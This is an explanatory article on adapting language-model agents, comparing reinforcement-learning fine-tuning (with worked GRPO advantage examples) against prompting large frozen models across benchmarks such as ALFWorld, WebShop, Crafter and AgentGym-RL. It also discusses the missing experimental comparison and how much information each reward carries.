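# Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language-model agents compared with prompting large frozen models

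## What are the two ways of fitting a language model to an agent task?

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in an environment, such as a website, a code repository or a text game, over several turns. At each turn, the model reads an observation, which is a text description of the current situation, and writes an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and sends back the next observation.

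A model that writes fluent answers can still do badly in a particular environment, where it may try commands that don't work or look for things in the wrong places. Developers can deal with this in two ways. The first is to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The usual method is reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions from the better-scored attempts more likely. The second way is prompting, which leaves the weights alone and changes the model's input by adding instructions, worked examples or records of earlier attempts. A model is called frozen if nobody changes its weights for the task at hand, however much training it had before.

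*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's behaviour as a policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, a probability distribution over what the model writes next, given its weights $\theta$ and its context $c$ (the text in its input). If the architecture is fixed, experience can affect later behaviour by changing $c$ or $\theta$.

Changing $\theta$ takes more work than prompting a frozen model, but only sometimes produces a better agent. When it doesn't, the usual explanations fail to separate three factors: how much the agent learns from each attempt, how capable the model was before training, and how well the learning transfers to other environments.

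### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prints a complete run of this loop in ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated homes. The game lists what is in the room, including thirteen cabinets, a fridge, a dining table and a sink, and tells the agent to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. The agent first reasons in text that it must find a lettuce, clean it at the sink and bring it to the table, and that the fridge is a likely place to start. It goes to the fridge, finds it closed, opens it and sees a cup, an egg and two potatoes. It then goes to the dining table, where a lettuce lies among fifteen other objects, takes the lettuce, walks to the sink, cleans it, walks back and puts it down. After these eight actions, the environment returns a reward, which in ALFWorld is 1 for success and 0 for anything else.

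One such run, from the first observation to success, failure or a time limit, is an attempt (a "rollout" in the RL literature), and its record is a trajectory. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a trajectory $\tau$ as the task instruction followed by one pair $(a_t, o_t)$ for every turn $t$ from 0 to $T$. Here $a_t$ is what the agent wrote at that turn (its reasoning and its action), and $o_t$ is the observation that came back. The reward $R(\tau)$ is a single number between 0 and 1, given at the end of the attempt.

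Some environments pay partial credit. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent might have to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are waterproof, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, define the reward at the moment of purchase as

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

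where $r_{\text{type}}$ marks the purchase down if it is the wrong kind of product altogether. An agent that buys waterproof, soft-soled sneakers at the right price but in the wrong colour satisfies three conditions out of four and earns 0.75. Only a reward of exactly 1 counts as a success, so WebShop has both an average score and a (lower) success rate, and it matters which of the two a study reports.

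### Prompting a frozen model

The simplest prompt is a set of instructions. For example, the ALFWorld template in *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) contains the task, the number of steps taken, the most recent observations and actions, the current observation and a list of possible actions, followed by instructions to reason step by step and choose one action from the list.

A prompt can also include examples, which are complete trajectories that solve similar tasks. The lettuce run above is one of these. Yao, Zhao and their co-workers wrote it by hand and placed it in the input of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, whose weights they left frozen. Their contribution was the format, called ReAct (for "reasoning" and "acting"), which lets the agent write a thought in free text as an additional kind of action. A thought stays in the context, where it can influence every later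 action, but it doesn't change the environment, and the game returns only "OK".

To test whether the thoughts helped, Yao and colleagues ran a control with the same example trajectories but the thoughts deleted. They built six prompts for each type of task and played 134 ALFWorld games. Without thoughts, the agent solved 45% of the games with the best prompt, and it tended to split the goal up wrongly or lose track of where things were. With thoughts, it solved 57% on average across the six prompts. Its success rate ranged from 48% to 71% depending on the prompt, although the prompts differed only in which two examples they contained and in what order.

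Researchers still use the ReAct format, long after PaLM went out of use. The WebShop instructions in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) require a thought before each action, and Xi and colleagues use the format for the agents they train with RL. A trained agent therefore also has a prompt, and the two approaches differ in whether anyone changes the model's weights.

Finally, the context can hold a record of the agent's earlier tasks. In-context learning here means that the agent improves on later tasks because of this record. Mirtaheri and colleagues do this simply, by replaying old attempts as conversations that include the observations and the final outcome. Because the input has a limited length, one version drops the oldest attempts to make room for new ones, while another stops adding attempts once the space is full. They also vary whether failed attempts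 are included. Other systems turn past attempts into written reflections or reusable workflows. Prompt optimisation goes further by automatically searching for better instructions and scoring each candidate on sample tasks.

An agent can use a stored attempt on the next task, with no training run in between. But the model must process the extra text at every turn, and each experience included leaves less room for others.

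### Supervised fine-tuning on trajectories

The older way of putting experience into the weights is supervised fine-tuning. Someone collects trajectories that solve the task and trains the model to reproduce them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For WebShop, Yao and colleagues recorded people shopping and trained on 1,012 of their trajectories. A larger model can also supply the trajectories instead of people. In the ReAct work, PaLM-540B produced 3,000 trajectories with correct answers to search questions, which were used to fine-tune versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters.

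In all these cases the model learns from behaviour other than its own. An expert's trajectories show what to do in the situations an expert gets into, but give little information about how to recover from a mistake the expert would never make. In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) found early evidence that this matters. They trained the same small agent twice for an equal number of episodes, once on a fixed collection of expert demonstrations and once interactively, with the expert supplying the right action in situations the agent had reached by itself. When they moved both agents to a visual version of the game, the interactively trained agent solved 19% of tasks in familiar rooms and 10% in new ones, against 6% and 5% for the agent trained on demonstrations. The model was old and weak and its scores were low, but the difference is in the expected direction.

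### RL fine-tuning

RL fine-tuning takes all its training data from the agent's own attempts, so no one has to show it a solution. It needs a program that can score an attempt and an environment that can restart the same task repeatedly. *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the training framework Xi and colleagues used in their experiments, runs many copies of an environment in parallel for this purpose.

The aim is to find weights that maximise the expected reward,

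$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

or in words, the average reward the agent would collect if it went on making attempts for ever with its present weights. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the weights so that this average rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

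$s_t$ stands for everything the agent can see at turn $t$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the small change of weights that would make action $a_t$ more likely in $s_t$. The formula multiplies these changes by the reward of the whole attempt, adds them up and averages over attempts. Training then takes a small step in the resulting direction and repeats the process with new attempts. Only the agent's own actions appear in the sum, so the method doesn't require knowing how the environment works internally.

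The same formula describes supervised fine-tuning if the reward is always 1 and the trajectories come from a fixed file. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) classifies a family of methods this way, by where the data comes from and how much weight each piece of it gets. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model generates its own answers and trains only on the correct ones, falls between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

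The plain policy gradient is noisy. A success on an easy task says little about which actions were good, yet it gets the same weight as a success on a hard one. The standard cure is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the agent does on that task anyway. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the method in common use before, trains a second network to supply the estimate, and this network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and takes their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

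$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

that is, how far the attempt's reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. The advantage takes the place of $R(\tau)$ in the gradient. A positive one makes the actions of that attempt more likely, a negative one less likely.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the lettuce task, the group size that Xi and colleagues use, and two of them succeed. The rewards are two ones and six zeros. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they always do. Other outcomes give other numbers:

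| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. In the first and last rows, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and denominator are both zero. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero. The agent therefore learns nothing from the reward when all eight attempts fail, which is a serious limit for weak models. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards any group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. Partial credit reduces the problem. If one WebShop attempt earns 0.75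 and the other seven earn 0.5, the advantages differ even though no attempt succeeded.

When GRPO is used to train agents, it normally treats each attempt as a unit. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives every action in a trajectory the same advantage. If the lettuce run above were one of the two successes, the pointless trip to the fridge would get the same +1.73 as washing the lettuce. Such accidents should average out over many groups, because trips to the fridge also occur in failures. But this takes many attempts, since one number per attempt carries little information.

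Full GRPO also limits how far training changes the model in two ways. Clipping, which comes from PPO, removes the benefit of making an action still more or less likely once an update has changed its probability by a set proportion. GRPO also adds a penalty for differing from a reference copy of the model. Studies differ in these details. Mirtaheri and colleagues, for instance, leave out the penalty and the division by the standard deviation, so in the example, successes would get +0.75 and failures −0.25.

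Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the resources needed to update a model's weights. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices in each layer whose product is added to that layer's weights. *LoRA* (2021) reported that the method could cut the number of trained parameters on GPT-3 10,000-fold. An agent with such an adapter still counts as fine-tuned. Mirtaheri and colleagues, for example, apply GRPO to an adapter of rank 32, meaning that the thin side of each matrix is 32 numbers wide.

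In practice, supervised and RL training are often done in sequence. A model that cannot solve a task at all may first need training on example trajectories, a stage called supervised warm-up or cold start. "Base model" below means the model just before RL begins, whatever its earlier training.

### The test environments

Nine environments come up again and again in this literature.

- In WebShop the agent searches and clicks through a store with 1.18 million real products to buy one that fits a written request.
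- ALFWorld has six types of household task, such as heating an object or examining it under a lamp, with 3,553 training tasks.
- ScienceWorld is a simulated laboratory in text; *ScienceWorld* (2022) sets 30 tasks from elementary-school science.
- BabyAI, from *BabyAI* (2018), is a small grid of rooms with doors, keys, balls and boxes, where the agent follows orders such as picking up the red box. Language models play it through text descriptions of the grid.
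- TextCraft, from *ADaPT* (2023), asks for a Minecraft item that the agent must craft step by step from a list of recipes, some of them irrelevant.
- In SearchQA the agent queries a search engine and then answers a question.
- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box across a grid to a target without getting it stuck.
- In AppWorld the agent writes Python code that operates a set of simulated apps, such as a file system.
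- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, which the agent must fix by editing the code; hidden tests decide whether the fix works.

Software developers screened the issues in the last of these, SWE-bench Verified, for unfair tests and vague descriptions before OpenAI released it in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the description. The frontier models OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, and OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. A high absolute score therefore means little, but the damage is probably smaller when comparing two ways of adapting the same model, because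 both start from whatever the model has memorised.

### Measures of success

The basic measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Because one attempt per task is a noisy sample, Xi and colleagues make eight and report the average. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, then for that task

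$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

so an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time has a pass@8 of about 0.90.

Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ widely here. Imagine one that solves every task a quarter of the time, and another that always solves the same quarter of the tasks and never any of the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.25. The first has a pass@8 of 0.90, while the second stays at 0.25 however often it tries. A gap between the two measures shows that the agent can already find solutions it does not find reliably. (The 71% for the best of six ReAct prompts is a different quantity, the pass@1 of whichever prompt did best.)

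It also matters whether the agent is tested in an environment it trained in (held-in) or one it never trained in (held-out). Xi and colleagues train on one of five environments at a time and test on all five, so each training run gives one held-in result and four held-out ones. ALFWorld's "unseen" test set has new rooms with new layouts, but the commands and kinds of task are the same as in training, so it is still a held-in test for an agent trained in ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction between new tasks in a familiar environment and new environments, where the states, actions and rules may all differ.

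## When has a trained smaller model lost to a prompted larger one, and when has it won?

In 2022 and 2023, large frozen models with good prompts beat smaller agents trained for the task. From 2024, small open models trained with RL began to beat much larger commercial models, mostly in the environments they were trained in. These results are weak evidence about whether training or prompting works better, because almost all of the comparisons varied both the model and the method.

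### Early wins for prompting

The ReAct experiments compared the frozen PaLM-540B with agents that other researchers had trained. In ALFWorld, the trained agent was BUTLER, a small agent that had learned by imitation from 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task. The best of eight BUTLER agents solved 37% of the test games, while PaLM solved between 48% and 71%, depending on which of six prompts it was given. BUTLER did better on only one of the six types of task, cooling an object, where it solved every game and PaLM solved 86%.

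BUTLER learned only from demonstrations, so its defeat is not evidence about RL, but the WebShop comparison did include an RL agent. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM a single example, and it bought exactly the right product in 40.0% of 500 tasks. A small model trained on human shoppers' behavior succeeded in 29.1%, and in 28.7% after further RL on 10,587 shopping instructions. RL did raise the small model's average score from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, because it earned more partial credit. When Yao and colleagues removed the written thoughts from PaLM's prompt, its success rate fell to 30.1%, about level with the trained agents, so PaLM's lead came from reasoning in text, which the small agents did not do.

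The ALFWorld comparison also left out a stronger trained model. In 2021 Micheli and Fleuret fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on ALFWorld's training tasks, and it did much better than BUTLER. Yao and colleagues mention this result in a footnote but exclude it because the model had trained on all task types at once.

A year later, prompting beat RL in a game where RL was the standard approach. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, with 22 achievements that range from drinking water to finding a diamond. *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 read the source text of the paper that introduced the game and extract its objects, goals and rules. During play, a program turned each screen into a short description, and GPT-4 worked through nine linked questions, starting with which objects were in view and ending with the best action to take. GPT-4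 scored 27.3% with no practice, while the leading RL agent, DreamerV3, scored 14.5% after a million steps of practice.

The margin depends heavily on the measure. Crafter's score is

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

where $s_i$ is the percentage of games in which the agent unlocks achievement $i$. Because of the logarithm, going from never unlocking an achievement to unlocking it in 1% of games counts as much as going from 49% to 99%. The score therefore favours an agent that occasionally does something difficult, and GPT-4 made stone pickaxes and collected iron more than ten times as often as the RL agents. On plain reward, which mostly counts achievements, the two were nearly level: 12.3 ± 0.7 for GPT-4 and 11.7 ± 1.9 for DreamerV3.

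An RL agent starting from random weights has to find iron by chance before it can learn that iron is useful, whereas GPT-4 got this information from the paper in its prompt. But GPT-4 never placed a stone, an easy achievement, because the paper did not recommend it. Without the paper's contents in its prompt, the GPT-4 agent's reward fell to 0.5.

The choice of frozen model mattered as much as the prompt. With the same paper and questions, GPT-3.5 earned a reward of 3.3, slightly below the 4.2 of an ordinary PPO agent. *AgentKit* (2024) reports that the newer and cheaper GPT-4-turbo also played worse than GPT-4 under the same method, and its figures imply a reward little more than half of GPT-4's original one. The 2023 result therefore supports only the claim that GPT-4, with this prompt and this paper, could match or beat the RL agents of the day trained for a million steps.

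GPT-4 also had prior knowledge that applied to Crafter, although Wu and colleagues point out that the game appeared after the model's training data ended in September 2021. In *Mars* (2024), GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter's world, presumably because the rules mostly follow common sense. DreamerV3 is not a language model and had no such knowledge. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) combines the two approaches in an RL agent that receives hints from GPT-4 every ten steps. After a million steps, this agent outperformed both DreamerV3 and the purely prompted agent.

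RL can also start from a language model and build on its knowledge. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) did this in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, using Google's 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 in a text version of BabyAI. At each step the model assigned a probability to each of six possible actions, and PPO adjusted its weights. The model solved 80% of tasks after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A version of the same network that kept only its pretrained word embeddings was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps, as was a conventional small RL agent.

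Starting from a language model helped only if the model was large enough. An 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 learned more slowly than the 780-million-parameter version and performed worse at the end of training. On the simplest navigation task, RL also did better than imitation. Flan-T5 succeeded 82% of the time after RL, compared with 73% after training on an equal number of steps from a bot that never failed.

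Flan-T5's learned behavior depended on the wording of the environment. When Carta and colleagues replaced the action names with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", its success rate fell by 87%, to 12%. In French, its success rate on the simplest task was 2%, compared with 30% for random moves. The study shows that RL can turn a small language model into a competent agent, but it did not test whether prompting a larger model would have worked as well.

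At the time, some researchers doubted that prompting could go much further. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023), in *LMRL Gym*, argued that models trained to imitate text rarely ask clarifying questions or act now for a benefit several turns later. To help develop RL methods that address this, they built eight tasks, including chess, mazes, Twenty Questions and haggling over a car with a second language model as the customer. Each task comes with a fixed set of recorded attempts, many of them poor, so that an agent can learn from them before it acts for itself. They also noted that researchers had seldom compared RL methods for multi-turn problems on the same set of tasks.

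### Trained models catch up

By 2024, small trained agents were beating larger prompted models by wide margins. In *DigiRL* (2024), Bai, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to operate an Android phone from screenshots. Supervised training on human demonstrations gave a success rate of 17.7%, and RL raised it to 67.2%. An agent built by prompting GPT-4V, OpenAI's large vision model at the time, had a success rate of 8.3%.

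A smaller model also beat a larger prompted one at web browsing, once it was trained. WebArena is a set of working copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. In *WebRL* (2024), Qi, Liu and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on a 165-task version from 4.8% to 42.4%, while GPT-4-Turbo scored 17.6%. They started with supervised training, then used RL on new tasks generated from the agent's failures.

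Prompted frozen models were also improving, but smaller trained models still sometimes beat them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B in AppWorld with LOOP, a memory-saving variant of PPO. The trained agent beat OpenAI's o1, a much larger reasoning model, by nine percentage points. It had learned to look up an app's documentation before using the app and to make fewer unfounded assumptions.

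Better base models probably explain much of this reversal. BUTLER and the first WebShop agents began with little knowledge of language or the world, whereas Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B had already gone through large-scale pretraining and instruction tuning. Carta and colleagues also found an effect of model size in Flan-T5, which is consistent with this explanation.

*AgentGym-RL* offers the broadest comparison, across five environments. The table below gives success rates in percent for its best 7-billion-parameter agent and several frozen models. These figures come from the paper's results tables, which disagree with its text in places.

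| Environment | Qwen2.5-7B, frozen | Qwen2.5-7B, after RL | Qwen2.5-72B, frozen | Gemini 2.5 Pro, frozen | OpenAI o3, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.8 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| SearchQA | 18.8 | 38.3 | 26.5 | 36.5 | 49.5 |
| TextCraft | 42.0 | 91.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| BabyAI | 66.7 | 96.7 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 94.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 1.5 | 57.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 41.5 |
| Average | 27.7 | 61.8 | 42.8 | 51.8 | 62.5 |

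The trained agent beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in three environments and o3 in two, but some of the differences are too small to mean much. It clearly beat o3 in ScienceWorld, but its lead in BabyAI was only about two percentage points. In WebArena, it lost to Gemini by one task out of 50.

In ScienceWorld, the trained agent was much better than o3 at finding objects (89% against 57%) and at testing whether something conducts electricity (55% against 25%). It was worse at measuring things, and it never completed a chemistry-mixing task, while o3 completed 40% of them. In WebArena, it trailed o3 overall mainly because of the GitLab and forum tasks, where it scored 20% and o3 scored 80%. The agent had learned some routines very well and others not at all, a difference that can't be seen in its average score.

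These scores also depend partly on the training schedule. The best agent trained with a limit on turns per attempt that started low and rose over time. When the limit was high from the start, performance in the search environment improved quickly and then collapsed. With ordinary GRPO and no schedule, the same 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.5% and beat o3 only in ScienceWorld.

RL seems to have mostly improved reliability. Frozen Qwen2.5-7B solved 1.5% of ScienceWorld tasks in one attempt, and if every task had that same chance of success, 64 attempts at each would solve $1 - 0.985^{64} \approx 62\%$. *AgentGym-RL* reports a much smaller gap between the trained and frozen models with 64 attempts per task than with one. With 64 attempts, the trained model's improvement was 7.05% in ScienceWorld and 5.5% in search. The training still has some value, because an agent that has to try 64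 times needs a way to recognise the successful attempt.

More recent RL studies still compare their agents with older commercial models. *Depth Before Breadth* (November 2026) trains Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in ALFWorld and WebShop, and its closed-model baselines are GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. SCOUT, an RL method for weak base models, also reports beating Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both baselines are now several generations old, so beating them is good evidence that training works but not that a small trained agent would beat a frontier model from late 2026.

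### Which tasks still need the larger model?

A small trained model that matches a large one on a task may owe little to its training if small frozen models can already do the task. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, measured how well small models perform without task-specific training. They ran GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters on 30 tasks, for a total of 16,542 scored runs. All the tasks use the same eight simple tools on a small invented database, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.

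The tasks form six levels of difficulty. The best open model overall was Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, and its success rates compare with GPT-5's as follows:

| Level | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| One tool call | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Two calls, the second using the result of the first | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| A choice that depends on an intermediate result | 53.3% | 51.1% |
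| Combining several sources that may conflict | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| A long plan under lasting constraints | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Overall | 60.0% | 59.6% |

Karmakar and Chatterjee decided beforehand to count a difference within ten percentage points as equivalence, and the overall result meets that test. On the three middle levels, the scores are close, but the sample was too small to establish equivalence. Gemma cost about one-fifteenth as much per solved task when run on a desktop computer.

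GPT-5 scored poorly on the easiest level because of one task, summarising an incident. It paraphrased the source in technical terms that did not match the scoring program's keywords. Karmakar and Chatterjee treat this as a real failure because smaller models passed. But a keyword check can also reject a correct paraphrase. Leaving the task out would put GPT-5 about three points ahead overall.

The larger model has a slight advantage on long plans, based on five successes in 49 runs. Ministral 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, solved 16% of its runs at this level. GPT-5 usually failed by giving up early or making a plan without carrying it out, while Gemma failed by running out of steps or trying to call tools that did not exist.

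Small changes to the set-up could matter more than model size. On one long task, Ministral 3 did the work correctly but wrote its answer as text instead of submitting it. Adding a sentence that told it to call the submission tool raised its success on that task from none of five runs to all five. The same sentence had no effect on four other models, which failed before they reached that point. Doubling GPT-5's step limit raised its success on this task from one run in nine to four in nine. A prompt that divided the work into planning, acting and submitting lowered the scores of all four models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tried it on, by 5 to 33 points.

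None of these models trained on AgentFloor's tasks, so the study compares different models rather than testing training against prompting. Its results do suggest that a trained small agent has most to gain on long plans, where both kinds of model have plenty of room for improvement. On single tool calls, there is almost no gap to close.

### The missing comparison

The main head-to-head results, with the one study that had no larger opponent, are these:

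| Source | Environment | Trained agent | Score | Frozen agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 2022 | ALFWorld | BUTLER; 100,000 expert trajectories per task type | 37% | PaLM, 540B | 71% (best prompt) |
| Yao and colleagues, 2022 | WebShop | Small model; 1,012 human trajectories, then RL on 10,587 instructions | 28.7% | PaLM, 540B | 40.0% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | Crafter | DreamerV3; 1 million steps | 14.5% | GPT-4 | 27.3% |
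| Carta and colleagues, 2023 | BabyAI in text | Flan-T5, 780M; 600,000 steps | about 90% | None larger | – |
| *DigiRL*, 2024 | Android phone | Vision-language model, 1.3B | 67.2% | GPT-4V | 8.3% |
| *WebRL*, 2024 | WebArena, 165 tasks | Llama-3.1, 8B | 42.4% | GPT-4-Turbo | 17.6% |
| LOOP, 2025 | AppWorld | Qwen2.5, 32B | about 71% | o1 | about 62% |
| *AgentGym-RL*, 2025 | Average of five | Qwen2.5, 7B; groups of 8 attempts per task (4 in WebArena) | 61.8% | o3 | 62.5% |

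Every row with two scores changes both the model and the method. A fair test of the method would need four results:

| | Prompted only | Trained in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker model** | Often reported, as a baseline | The trained agent |
| **Stronger model** | The frozen frontier model | Usually empty |

The bottom-right cell is usually empty because outside researchers don't have access to the weights of o3 or Gemini, and RL on the largest open models is expensive. Without that result, nobody can tell whether training would have improved the stronger model too.

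The headline comparison runs diagonally across this table. Write $S$ for the success rate, with one subscript for the model (weak or strong) and one for the method (prompted or trained). The difference between the trained weak model and the prompted strong one is then

$$S_{\text{weak, trained}} - S_{\text{strong, prompted}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{weak, trained}} - S_{\text{weak, prompted}})}_{\text{gain from training}} - \underbrace{(S_{\text{strong, prompted}} - S_{\text{weak, prompted}})}_{\text{gap between the models}}$$

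Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score in *AgentGym-RL* by 34.0 points. The untrained model was 34.8 points behind o3, so the trained one still loses to o3 by 0.8 points. But it was only 15.0 points behind Qwen2.5-72B, so the same training puts it 19.0 points ahead of that model. The result depends on which larger model is used for comparison, and a researcher can nearly always find one weak enough for the trained model to beat.

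*AgentGym-RL* compares a smaller and a larger model, each with and without training, though at a smaller scale. It applies the same GRPO training to Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Averaged over the five environments, training raises the 3-billion model's score from 18.1% to 46.9% and the 7-billion model's from 27.7% to 57.5%. The trained 3-billion model easily beats the frozen 7-billion one and slightly outscores the frozen 72-billion one. But the 7-billion model gained just as much from training, about 30 points, and its trained version scored highest.

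The average hides a difference between environments. In ScienceWorld, the larger model gained more from training, improving by 49 points while the smaller improved by 21.5. In TextCraft, the smaller model gained more, 61 points against 47, partly because the larger had less room to improve. A comparison of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters also doesn't show what would happen to a frontier model.

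The ReAct paper, best known for showing that prompting can beat training, also includes a similar test in which training won. It compared prompting with supervised fine-tuning in the PaLM family on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia searches. The 8- and 62-billion-parameter models did worse when prompted with ReAct examples than with any of three simpler formats. After fine-tuning on the 3,000 trajectories from PaLM-540B, the 8-billion model beat every prompted version of the 62-billion one, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompted version of PaLM-540B. In this test, a modest amount of training outweighed a roughly eightfold difference in size. The training was supervised, so the result doesn't show what RL would have done.

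*Depth Before Breadth* reports results for prompted weak models, which the ReAct comparison on ALFWorld and WebShop lacked. With ReAct prompting, Qwen2.5-7B solves 31.2% of ALFWorld tasks and Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 12.8%, while PaLM-540B averaged 57% in 2022. The test settings differ, so these results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that PaLM's win over BUTLER depended at least as much on the model as on the prompt.

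The studies also differ in how much work went into the prompting. Wu and colleagues designed a nine-question procedure for one game, whereas the frozen models in *AgentGym-RL* were given general instructions and a list of actions. Automatic prompt optimisers such as GEPA can improve instructions like these, so the frozen models' scores are not an upper limit on what prompting can achieve.

The frozen models also changed over these years. When Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM, it had been trained only to predict text. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) describes using RL to teach both models how and when to use tools. DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that it generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for RL on agent tasks.

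The comparison between Qwen2.5-7B and o3 is between a small model trained with narrow RL and a large one trained with broad RL, so a win for o3 would not be evidence against RL. If Qwen wins, the most likely reason is that it was trained in the test environment and o3 was not. Researchers can also train a small model on many environments at once, which would make its training more like o3's.

A small model trained in one environment can outperform a larger, broadly trained model there. *AgentGym-RL* tested the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, whose RL concentrated on single-turn reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 solved 93% of tasks in both TextCraft and BabyAI but only 4.5% in ScienceWorld, where a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained in that environment solved 22.5%.

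## Why does RL need so many attempts, and can rewriting the prompt learn from fewer?

Training a small model with RL in one environment can make it better there than a much larger model, but the training takes many attempts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gave GRPO, an RL method, 24,000 attempts at each of six tasks. The paper's own method, which rewrites a frozen model's prompt, used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task and scored higher on five of the six. RL needs more attempts because it learns from a single number per attempt, whereas a model that rewrites prompts can read the record of what went wrong.

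### One number for many actions

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so identifying which actions helped requires comparing many attempts. Suppose an agent checks the dining table first in half of its attempts at the lettuce task, and that this raises its success rate from 20% to 30%. Over $n$ attempts, the standard error of the difference in success rate between the two halves is about $\sqrt{0.75/n}$. The 10-point difference reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance, after about 300 attempts.

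GRPO's gradient depends on the same comparison, made for all the agent's actions at once, although GRPO doesn't run a test like this. A person reading the transcripts could probably work out the lesson from a handful of them.

### The information in a reward

Information theory limits how much a reward can teach. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, finding out whether an attempt passed or failed provides on average

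$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 |

When an agent succeeds 1% of the time, a success provides 6.6 bits because it is so surprising, but a failure provides only about 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt. The formula is symmetric, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time also averages 0.08 bits and, by this measure, improves just as slowly.

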